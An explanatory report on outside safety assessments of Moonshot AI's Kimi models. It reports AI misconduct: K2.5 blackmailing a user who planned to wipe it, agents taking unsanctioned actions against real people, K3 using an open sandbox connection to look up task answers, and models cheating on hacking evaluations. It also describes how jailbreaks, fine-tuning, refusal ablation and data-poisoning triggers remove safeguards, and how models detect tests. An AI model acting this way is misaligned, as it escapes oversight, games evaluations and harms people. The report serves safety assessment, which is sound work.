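# Outside assessments of Moonshot AI's safety practices and the risks of its Kimi models

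## Moonshot, the Kimi models and the people who test them

Moonshot AI is an artificial intelligence company in Beijing that develops the Kimi chatbot and the large language models behind it. Yang Zhilin, Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin, friends from Tsinghua University, founded it in March 2023. Alibaba and Tencent are among its main investors. The company has about 300 employees, and a funding round in July 2026 valued it at $35 billion. Since July 2025 Moonshot has let anyone download its main models, and government institutes, consultancies and independent researchers have tested them for dangerous skills and weak protection against misuse.

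A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. Whoever has them can run the model without the developer's involvement. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. People often call such models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most releases leave out the training data and training code.

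| Model | First available | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion parameters |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | Reasons at length before answering; can use software tools hundreds of times in a row |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Reads images and video; can direct up to 100 copies of itself as helpers |
| Kimi K2.6 | First half of 2026 | Successor to K2.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 2.8 trillion parameters |
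| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | K3 with much more training on top |

Moonshot offered its last two models on its own service first and published the weights later. In its launch post of 16 July, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI promised the weights by 27 July. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, confirmed that they went up on 27 July on Hugging Face, the main public site for downloading models. For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI set a release date of 4 November for the weights in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release on 5 November.

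The gap is testers' last chance to find a problem while the developer can still hold the model back. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. They could run only some of their tests because of how K3 was hosted.

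### What open weights change

A company that hosts a model on its own servers can protect it in layers. Training teaches the model to refuse certain requests. Filters, often smaller models, check both the user's request and the model's answer. The company can also keep logs and close the accounts of people who abuse the service. If somebody finds a hazard, the company can patch the model or pull it from distribution, as Casper and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

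The safeguards a developer runs around a model do not come with the downloaded weights. Users of an open model can trivially disable content filters, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), and Tse and colleagues conclude that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies once the weights are public. Moonshot cannot see what people do with their copies, and releasing a safer version does not change the copies they already have. The licence for K2 did not forbid dangerous uses either. Moonshot added one paragraph to the permissive MIT licence, which Willison (2026) quotes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. That paragraph only requires very large commercial products to display the name "Kimi K2".

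The remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse, which people can get around in two ways. The less drastic way is a jailbreak, an input written to make a model give help it was trained to refuse. A user might present the request as a scene in a novel or bury it in a long programming task. Jailbreaks work on both hosted and downloaded models and don't change the weights. A host that notices a jailbreak can block it for all its users at once, but the same jailbreak keeps working on every downloaded copy.

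Fine-tuning changes a finished model's weights through a short extra round of training on chosen examples. Companies use it for purposes such as adapting a model to legal work, but it can also teach a model to comply with requests it used to decline. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Researchers have tried to build in resistance, for instance by making a model forget dangerous knowledge in a way that is hard to reverse. The best of these methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile training, according to the Singapore Consensus.

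Fine-tuning can undo the safety training of closed models too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper against restricting open models, cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to do this to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, with as few as ten hostile examples and for less than $0.20. The attack also worked on Meta's open Llama-2. The paper concludes that restricting open weights does not fix the more basic weakness. It is right that refusals are fragile in both kinds of model, but a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the examples, turn the customer away or shut down the altered model. Nobody can do that to a copy on a stranger's machine. Bengio and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that both kinds of model can have safeguards, but that those on open models are "much easier to remove".

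Removing hazardous material from the training data is another protection, and it still works after a user downloads the model. The model never learns the skill, so a user cannot switch it back on. Tse and colleagues rate this among the most durable defences, which makes it an exception to their remark about safety training. The defence is incomplete because a user can still give the model the missing information. Moonshot reports that it removed hacking-related material from the training data for K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

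The size of the newer models also limits who can misuse them. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends running them on 64 or more linked AI chips. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the risk from the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, but they add that one capable team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. With a model as large as K3, however, ordinary users would still need someone willing to host the altered copy.

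### Why the service and the weights can give different results

A test of Moonshot's own service measures the model together with whatever filters Moonshot runs, while a test of the downloaded weights, on rented machines or through another hosting company, leaves those filters out. Suppose a tester sends both the same question about a virus. On Moonshot's service, a filter may block the question and return an empty reply, which the scoring program counts as a refusal. The downloaded model receives the question and answers it. The refusal rate, the share of test requests that a model declines, is then higher for the service than for the weights, and both figures are correct. A filter that blocks harmless biology exam questions can also make a test understate the model's knowledge.

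*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) is built around a comparison of K3 with and without Moonshot's filter. One arm used K3 on Moonshot's servers, with the filter active and the model's step-by-step reasoning switched on. The other used the official weights at the hosting company Together, without the filter and with reasoning switched off. Agarwal warns that some of the refusal figures from the first arm reflect Moonshot's filter, not the model. Because the arms also differ in reasoning, a gap between their results could come from the filter, the reasoning or both.

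The right arrangement to test depends on which user the tester has in mind. For someone using the Kimi app, it is the hosted service. Neither arrangement is right for an attacker with money and skill, who would fine-tune the weights first. The Singapore Consensus therefore says that a worst-case assessment of an open model must include malicious fine-tuning. This is expensive for a model of K3's size, but a tester who skips it measures only a lower bound on what a determined group could make the model do.

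### Three questions about a model

Some assessments measure what the model can do. They focus mainly on dual-use capabilities, which are skills, for example in biology or hacking, that serve both legitimate and harmful ends. One example is ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University that UK AISI and CAISI used on K3. It gives a model 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and records how far the model gets from crashing the program towards running code of its choice.

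Others test what the model refuses. They might send a few hundred harmful requests, such as for instructions to make a nerve agent, and count how many the model declines. Careful testers also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. In red-teaming, a more aggressive version, testers attack the system as a misuser would, using jailbreaks and, if they have the weights, fine-tuning.

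The remaining question concerns the company: what it discloses, and what it has prepared for. Here the evidence is documents and conduct. An assessor might look for a frontier safety framework, a published policy that names dangerous capability levels and the precautions each one triggers, and then check whether the company followed it at the last release. Tse and colleagues offer a case from Z.AI, another Chinese developer. Citing dual-use risks, Z.AI gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners first, widened access afterwards, and published the weights only when it had finished its safety evaluations. (Z.AI co-wrote the framework that tells this story, so the account is partly the company's own.)

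A good answer to one of these questions does not imply a good answer to another. A model that cannot write a working attack may refuse nothing and still be fairly harmless. A highly skilled model may refuse nearly every harmful request on its maker's website but stop refusing after an afternoon of fine-tuning elsewhere. In their K3 test, UK AISI and CAISI ran the closed American models with system-level safeguards off so that refusals would not count as failures. The public versions have those safeguards on, so the test compares the models' skill and does not show what an ordinary customer could obtain.

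What a company discloses is also separate from how safely its model behaves. A company can publish an excellent safety policy and still release a model that is easy to jailbreak. If a company publishes almost nothing, its current model may happen to refuse harmful requests well, but outsiders can't tell whether the next one will.

### The assessors and their interests

Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety and governance, is the assessor geographically closest to Moonshot. SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a profile of Concordia's founder on a Singapore government website, calls it a "social enterprise". Tse is a former J.P. Morgan banker who is also affiliated with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. Concordia runs a monitoring platform that scores models from leading Chinese and Western developers on hacking, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. Loss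 of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot correct it. Concordia also publishes a newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, where Wagner and Lindblad (2026) covered the cyber restrictions in Kimi.

Concordia describes itself as independent, but it works closely with the industry it monitors. Three of the eight named contributors to its open-weight framework are from Z.AI, whose GLM models compete directly with Kimi, and Tse has advised some of the world's leading AI firms, according to the Bush China Foundation's *Brian Tse*. A consultancy in that position has reasons to stay on good terms with Chinese developers and to keep AI risk on the agenda. These incentives are not evidence that its scores are skewed. Many of the scores rest on public tests that others can repeat, so any bias would more likely lie in Concordia's choice of tests and the weight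 it gives each one.

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the US Department of Commerce, and its choice of what to measure reflects national rivalry. When CAISI tested K2 Thinking in November 2025, it ranked the model against American and Chinese competitors, counted its downloads, and checked how closely its answers followed Chinese Communist Party talking points. Downloads and censorship have little to do with whether a model helps someone build a weapon, though they may matter a good deal to a commerce department. Relations had worsened by the time of the K3 test in July 2026, the same month the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. UK AISI belongs to an allied government, so it is a partial check on CAISI but not a neutral one. However, both institutes can test American models with the safeguards off, which most private testers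 cannot do. They can therefore compare Kimi's capabilities with those of its closed rivals on roughly equal terms.

Security firms have a more obvious interest, because they sell testing and protection, and an alarming jailbreak rate is good advertising for both. However, they also tend to have the most practice at attacking models. Non-profit testers have nothing to sell, but they need donors, who often give because they already worry about AI.

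Small testers of either kind also depend on Moonshot's competitors for their tools. Agarwal, whose audit appeared under the name Anzen Research, used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to grade K3's answers, and OpenAI revoked Agarwal's access over the biology questions in the test. Agarwal published logs of the runs, which lets others check much of the work. Moonshot had four days to reply before the audit was published.

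Commentators also assess Moonshot, mostly without running tests. Some write about policy, like a contributor to Tech Policy Press who asked why officials in Beijing had tolerated the open release of K3. Others work for Moonshot's competitors. Anthropic is the clearest case, since it accused Moonshot in February 2026, and again in September, of using thousands of fraudulent or disguised accounts to train Kimi on the output of Claude models. Its staff know a great deal about testing but have an obvious interest in Kimi being judged unsafe. American companies that have built products on Kimi, including the coding firms Cursor and Cognition, benefit if it is judged safe.

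## The K2 models: first tests and Concordia AI's monitoring, 2025 to mid-2026

The security firm SPLX ran test attacks on Kimi K2 in the month it came out. SplxAI's *We Broke Kimi K2, the New Open Model, in Minutes* (2025) scores the model (higher is better) under three conditions: with no system prompt, with a basic one typical of business software, and with a "hardened" one written by SPLX's own tool. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a company places before every conversation when it builds a product on a model. SPLX also tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 under the same three conditions.

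| System prompt | Model | Security | Safety | Business alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Kimi K2 | 1.55% | 4.47% | 0.00% |
| None | Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.63% | 39.72% | 0.00% |
| Basic | Kimi K2 | 44.56% | 65.08% | 72.52% |
| Basic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.98% | 99.20% | 93.81% |
| Hardened | Kimi K2 | 59.52% | 82.70% | 86.39% |
| Hardened | Claude Sonnet 4 | 83.69% | 98.77% | 92.97% |

SPLX does not define the three scores or say how many attacks it ran, so readers cannot convert 1.55% into a share of dangerous requests. Its published examples of failures range from directions for making an explosive to insults such as "chaotic zombie". The comparison with Claude is more useful because both models were tested in the same set-ups. K2 did worse at every level where the two differed, and its security score with the hardened prompt was lower than Claude's with the basic prompt.

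SPLX sells both the hardening tool and the testing, and its post ends by inviting readers to order a test. One of the post's headline claims, that Claude with no prompt beat the hardened K2 on safety, contradicts its own figures of 39.72% for Claude and 82.70% for K2. The hardened scores may also overstate how well the tool works. The tool rewrites the prompt in response to earlier failures, so if SPLX then repeated the same attacks, it was partly testing K2 on attacks the prompt had been rewritten to stop.

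A company that uses K2 for a customer-service chatbot can write a careful system prompt, but someone who downloads the weights to get help with a bomb won't use one, so the first row is more relevant to that person.

### CAISI's evaluation of K2 Thinking

K2 Thinking followed in November 2025. CAISI published its evaluation on 12 December and judged K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though behind the leading American models. The table shows selected results as the percentage of tasks each model solved; gpt-oss is OpenAI's open-weight model.

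| Test | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (attacks on known software flaws) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (hacking-competition puzzles) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
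| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 86.2 |

K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test and came close in science, but it was well behind on hacking. CAISI called it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The two models tied on Cybench, but K2 Thinking led by almost 14 points on CVE-Bench, so CAISI's description fits the Cybench result better. For misuse, the comparison with other downloadable models matters most, since attackers could already have those. K2 Thinking scored eight points higher than gpt-oss on CVE-Bench and nearly ten points lower on Cybench. Its release therefore gave attackers something new for the kind of hacking CVE-Bench tests, but little or nothing for the kind Cybench tests.

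CAISI also measured censorship by asking K2 Thinking questions in four languages and calculating the average percentage of Chinese Communist Party talking points its answers agreed with. The model scored about 26% in Chinese, level with DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. It scored 7% in English and showed very little censorship in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI warns against comparing these scores with those in its earlier report on DeepSeek, because it has since enlarged its set of questions.

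A month after its release, K2 Thinking had a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same point, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. Low downloads limit how many people have a copy, but a capable group needs only one copy to misuse the model.

CAISI's published summary contains no jailbreak test or refusal rate, so it cannot show whether K2 Thinking would help a criminal who asked it to hack. METR, an American non-profit that tests how well AI agents handle long tasks, also examined K2 Thinking. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists that work as a capability evaluation too.

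### How Concordia builds its Risk Index

In November 2025, Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tracks both the capabilities and the safeguards of models from 15 developers. Concordia reasoned that developers' own assessments follow no common standard and that one-off tests by outsiders do not show change over time. The platform addresses both problems by running the same public tests on all the models.

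Concordia first tests a model's capabilities in each of the platform's four domains. The cyber offence tests include WMDP-Cyber, which covers knowledge useful for attacks; an exploit-writing test from the CyberSecEval 2 suite; and Cybench, which CAISI also used. In biology, BioLP-Bench tests whether a model can find errors in a laboratory protocol, and parts of LAB-Bench test whether it can plan cloning experiments and read DNA and protein sequences. Concordia uses the results to give the model a Capability Score.

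Concordia then runs safety tests. It uses SOSBench and SciKnowEval to send harmful scientific requests and count refusals, and StrongReject to apply 31 jailbreak methods. For loss of control, it uses MASK, an honesty test, reasoning that a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions to the people overseeing it. Concordia uses these results to calculate a Safety Score, where higher is safer.

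The Risk Index combines the two scores. It goes up with capability and down with safety, so the worst position is that of a highly skilled model with weak safeguards. Suppose a model scores 90, 60 and 30 on three hacking tests, for an average capability of 60. It scores 90 for refusing harmful requests and 70 for resisting jailbreaks, an average safety of 80. The simplest rule that behaves like the index is to multiply capability by the share of safety that is missing:

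Risk = 60 × (1 − 0.80) = 12

A second model with the same skill and a safety of only 40 gets 60 × 0.60 = 36, three times the risk. If its developer then raises its capability to 80 and leaves safety alone, the result is 48. (The scores are invented, and Concordia's own formula may weigh the parts differently.)

In its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, Concordia found that models that reason before answering had much higher Capability Scores than those that do not, but similar Safety Scores. The last step in the example resembles this finding.

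### From the first report to version 2.0

In that first report, Concordia found that the highest Risk Index reached by any model had risen over the previous year in all four domains: by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. These figures are running maximums, so one high-risk release can raise them permanently, even if the same developer's later models are safer. They reflect the riskiest model to date rather than the typical one.

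The indices for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude stayed low in every domain. Those for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, spiked early and then declined in the three misuse domains. Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply in biology, and xAI's Grok rose sharply in loss of control. Concordia's ten headline findings mention neither Kimi nor Z.AI's GLM models, so they can't be used to rank Moonshot against its Chinese rivals. The trends do show that Chinese developers differ a good deal, and that DeepSeek's or Alibaba's record is a poor guide to Moonshot's.

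Safeguards were generally poor. On SOSBench's biology questions, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of harmful requests, while 35% refused fewer than 20%. The best models had also overtaken human experts on some biology tests, with four beating them at troubleshooting protocols. On the jailbreak test, 40% of models scored above 80, but only the GPT and Claude families did so consistently. Honesty scores were lower still, with only four models above 80 on MASK and 30% of models below 50.

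Concordia also found that open-weight and closed models had similar capability and safety overall, although the strongest models were mostly closed. In biology, open-weight models scored notably lower. The safety finding covers only how often the models refuse as released, before anyone has tampered with the weights.

Concordia announced its report for the first quarter of 2026 on 29 May, in the newsletter that Wagner and Lindblad write for it. It mainly found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety in the loss-of-control domain stagnated. One plausible reason is that refusals are easier to train than honesty under pressure. A company that sees a poor biology score can collect more harmful biology questions and teach the model to decline them. To train honesty under pressure, the trainer has to know what the model takes to be true.

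On 19 July 2026 Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. In August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. This rise is much larger than the 17% to 50% in the first report, but it is compatible with the improvement in safeguards that Concordia had reported in May. Under the simple rule above, if a model's capability rises from 20 to 80 and its safety from 50 to 60, its risk still rises from 10 to 32.

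Some of the jump could also come from the new version. If version 2.0 uses harder tests or a different formula, its figures are comparable with the old ones only where Concordia has rescored the older models. What it means for a model to cross a threshold also depends on the kind of threshold. In a risk framework that Concordia wrote with the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 2025, a "yellow line" is an early warning that calls for stronger precautions, while a "red line" marks an intolerable danger that calls for suspending development or release.

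Neither the May nor the August headline finding gives a result for Kimi. The August finding may not cover Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched only three days before version 2.0. Concordia's monitoring is good evidence that Moonshot's field was becoming more dangerous, but its headline findings don't measure Moonshot's share of that danger.

### What a benchmark index misses

A Risk Index depends on its underlying tests, and the same test can give very different results when different organizations run it. The highest Cybench score in Concordia's first report was 40.0, although the platform included GPT-5, which scored 73.5 in CAISI's testing. Such scores can vary with the number of attempts, the choice of tasks and the software tools the tester provides. K2 Thinking also scored 40.0 in CAISI's testing, so adding that result to Concordia's list would wrongly suggest that Kimi was as good at hacking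 as the best model there, when CAISI had found it far behind GPT-5.

For an open-weight model, the larger omission is tampering, because a Safety Score counts refusals that a user may be able to remove. One method, ablation, requires no training. The user finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusal and deletes it from the weights. Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin reported experiments of this kind on the trillion-parameter K2 in July 2026. Ablation can damage a model's other skills, and it gets harder as models grow, but K2's size did not prevent it. In the worked example, removing all the refusals lowers both models' safety to zero and raises their risk to 60, from 12 for the first model and 36 for the second.

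Counting refusals can mislead even when nobody has tampered with the model. In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of technology, published a pilot study of 27 models from various countries, including one Kimi model. It graded nearly 2,500 responses to requests connected with terrorism, each sent once, with no jailbreak and no follow-up. The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases, they warned that the request was dangerous but then supplied the content, which a poorly designed scoring program could count as a refusal. About a third of all responses gave real help beyond what a web search would provide.

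When the testers changed a request's stated purpose from causing harm to doing research and left the technical content alone, the models complied 42% of the time instead of 17%. They refused about 80% of requests about explosives but helped with roughly two-thirds of those about avoiding detection, planning with AI agents and autonomous operations. A safety test made up mostly of questions about weapons would miss that weakness. Claude and Falcon3, a model from Abu Dhabi, were the safest models tested, with MiniMax close behind. The published findings give no separate figure for Kimi, and the averages include two models whose safety training third parties had deliberately removed.

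Fixed questions are also unlikely to expose a hidden trigger. An attacker can create one through data poisoning, which means planting examples in the training data, so that the model misbehaves when it meets a particular phrase. Some research indicates that data poisoning takes relatively few resources whatever the size of the model, according to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). A model with a hidden trigger could score well on every public benchmark. Neither SPLX nor CAISI reported looking for such a trigger in the K2 models.

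### Whether Kimi behaves differently under test

All these scores rest on the assumption that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses the term "evaluation awareness" for cases where a model recognises that it is being evaluated and changes its behaviour as a result.

Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 60% for evaluation awareness, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. The American model Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80%, the highest in the same comparison, according to a report on the site of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. Concordia had rated the Claude family as consistently low-risk, so the doubt about test results extends to the models with the best safety records. Neo Research also found that K2.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max resisted an old jailbreak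 known as "Do Anything Now", which still worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro. This counts modestly in Kimi's favour, since a developer can easily train a model to resist a famous jailbreak.

UK AISI tested K2.5 directly for a change in behaviour, using a scenario from Anthropic. In it, an AI system learns that a user plans to wipe it that afternoon and that the user is having an affair. The testers watch whether it threatens to reveal the affair. The scenario has been criticised. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* recounts that most news coverage left out that the researchers behind it had set out to produce blackmail and had tried repeatedly. The rate of blackmail in such a scenario therefore does not show how often a model would blackmail someone in an office.

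The UK researchers' comparison avoids most of that problem because every run used the same scenario. In about a quarter of the runs, K2.5 wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. It was about as likely to blackmail in those runs as in the others. A separate experiment, built around an email about funding, gave a similar result, although K2.5 mentioned a test in only about 7% of those runs. UK AISI did find signs that Z.AI's model, GLM-5, behaved better when it suspected a test.

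Testers have a better chance of seeing K2.5's bad behaviour if the model does not hide it when it suspects a test. The K2.5 result is therefore mildly reassuring about the tests, but less so about the model, because it went on blackmailing people.

The method also misses any recognition of a test that a model doesn't write down. If K2.5 silently recognised the scenario in every run, it was aware of the test in both groups, and their similarity does not show whether suspicion affects its behaviour. The difference between 25% and 7% could mean that K2.5 was less suspicious of the funding email, or that the email was so obviously artificial that the model had no need to reason about it. UK AISI has tried a more direct method, called steering, on GLM-5. In steering, researchers alter a model's internal activity while it runs to suppress its recognition of a test. If K2.5 blackmailed at the same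 rate under steering, that would be much stronger evidence that suspicion makes no difference to it.

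## Kimi K3 under test, July to September 2026

Before Moonshot released K3's weights, UK AISI and CAISI measured the model's hacking skills with ExploitBench and a simulated attack on a company network. ExploitBench covers 41 browser flaws, and the model receives the patch that fixes each one. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that the test checks for 16 milestones on the way to a full attack, and that the score is the percentage of available milestones the model reaches across the 41 flaws.

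The simulated attack, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws on which the model ran code of its choice | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
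| Network attacks completed in ten attempts | 1 | Not reported | 6 and 7 (the two best models) |

The 76% average for the leading American models comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. On both tests, K3 beat GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model at hacking. However, its 32% score came entirely from the lower milestones. It never achieved the top one, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target.

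The score of zero doesn't rule out a low success rate, because a model that could take over the engine on 5% of such flaws would still fail on all 41 about one time in eight.

### One success in ten attempts

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. This shows that it can, but ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 45%.

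The comparison with the best closed models is also less certain than it appears, because six successes in ten attempts give a confidence interval of about 26% to 88%, which overlaps with K3's. The average step reached is better evidence of a gap because it also counts how far the failed attempts got.

An attacker may not need a reliable tool. At a success rate of 10%, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. At 1%, the same chance takes about 230. In a real company each failure might alert the security staff, but the simulation had no active defenders or defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts. Its designers had also deliberately left a route through the network. UK AISI and CAISI therefore limited their conclusion to cases where someone directs K3 to attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" and gives it initial access to the network.

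The two institutes called their results preliminary. They based K3's overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone, whereas the other models' scores drew on more tasks and more kinds of hacking. Scores can also vary between assessments. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment of that model and 24% in the K3 comparison. K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2 is larger than that difference, but not by much.

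The closed American models ran without the filters that apply to paying customers. If those filters work, K3 could be more useful to a criminal than a subscription to one of the American models, despite its lower score.

The length of the closed models' lead also matters, because defenders can use that time to repair their software with closed models before attackers can download something similar. UK AISI had estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones on hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, and The Decoder judged that K3's results fit this pattern. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) also pointed to the narrowing gap. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models.

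K3 rivals the American models on general benchmarks but not on hacking, and The Decoder suggested that Anthropic's filters may be part of the reason. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the output of Anthropic's Fable. The filters block advanced hacking requests, so such output would contain little hacking for K3 to learn from. This is a guess, and there are simpler explanations, such as that Moonshot put less effort into training K3 to hack. When CAISI tested K2 Thinking in 2025, that model was also closer to its American rivals in science than in hacking. If The Decoder is right, K3's weakness at hacking was partly a side effect of a competitor's filters and is little evidence of caution by Moonshot.

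### Whether K3 declines hacking work

UK AISI and CAISI also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. They observed this during the capability tests and reported no refusal rate or jailbreak tests.

CAISI had examined GLM-5.2's safeguards in much more detail, in the assessment that NIST (2026) released on 17 July. It sent the model 30 requests with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose, such as evading common security defences. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve a long series of actions and no stated criminal purpose.

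CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2's safeguards do not fully prevent the model from helping with attacks when the request is not framed as openly malicious. A developer has a reason to leave this gap, because security staff build exploits to find out which flaws are dangerous, and a model that refused all such work would be useless to them. But a criminal can make the same requests without stating a motive.

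K3's result matches the permissive half of the findings on GLM-5.2. The joint test did not establish whether K3 would have refused the 30 malicious requests, so it does not show that K3 has weaker safeguards than GLM-5.2. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones. CAISI scored only whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct. It also described its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it did not remove the model's trained refusals.

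### Frontier Security and the open test environment

On 6 August 2026 Frontier Security, an American cybersecurity firm, reported that K3 had escaped a sandbox, a test environment isolated from outside systems and information. According to The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026), Frontier ran the test itself, in a sandbox built on UK AISI's benchmark software. Some coverage made it sound as if the sandbox belonged to the British government. The Bloomberg report in The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) described it as one "from" UK AISI.

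Frontier wanted to measure K3's defensive skills, but a configuration error had left the sandbox connected to the internet. K3 found the connection and used it to look up the answer to its task. Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* points out that K3 did not need a previously unknown software flaw to get out and did not attack anyone. "Escape" is therefore a strong word for what happened.

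The incident reflects worse on K3 if Frontier had told it to stay offline, because K3 would then have disobeyed an instruction. Without that instruction, K3 may have treated the connection as one more tool. A single reported incident also doesn't show how often K3 would do the same.

Yaron Singer, Frontier's chief executive, told Bloomberg that K3 lacks guardrails and that this makes it "a very good hacking model". The incident supports his claim about guardrails, at least for cheating on a test. It is weak evidence of hacking ability, since using an open connection takes little skill. The government test had also put K3 far behind the best American models.

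American models had done worse that summer. According to The Next Web, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta left their test environments and hacked outside organisations. Engadget attributes these incidents to an error by Irregular, a firm that ran evaluations for all three companies. But it also reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had broken out by exploiting a vulnerability in OpenAI's own systems.

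UK AISI had its own incident in late July, after deliberately giving agents internet access and switching off the developers' hacking filters. The incident did not involve an escape. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

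UK AISI announced in July that every model it tested tried to cheat on its hacking evaluations at least some of the time, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI defined cheating as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly forbidden action to reach the goal.

Frontier's better argument is about availability, since the K3 it tested was the version anyone could download, whereas the American models in these incidents were unreleased or had their safeguards lowered for the test. Frontier also warned, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard, that other models with similar access could find the same shortcut. If they do, a high benchmark score may show that a model found the answers rather than that it has the skill. Finding the answers can only raise scores, so it would not explain K3's low results in the government test.

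### Mindgard's warning to Moonshot

In July 2026 Mindgard, a British firm that sells security testing for AI systems, used jailbreaks on Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, Moonshot's name for a set-up in which K3 directs many copies of itself. Both gave advice on making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations, according to bdnews24's *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), which summarises the BBC's reporting. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told the BBC that a jailbroken Kimi also volunteered advice on other harmful subjects.

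bdnews24's account of Mindgard's findings includes no success rate and no expert judgement of whether the weapons advice would work. The findings show that a skilled attacker could get past the refusals, but a biologist would need to compare the answers with what is already in textbooks and online to judge how much they would help someone build a weapon.

Mindgard also believed that attackers could use a compromised K2.6 to run code on the servers running it and connect to the internet from there. That weakness would be in the hosted service, where the host could fix it, so Moonshot's response time mattered even though people already had copies of the weights.

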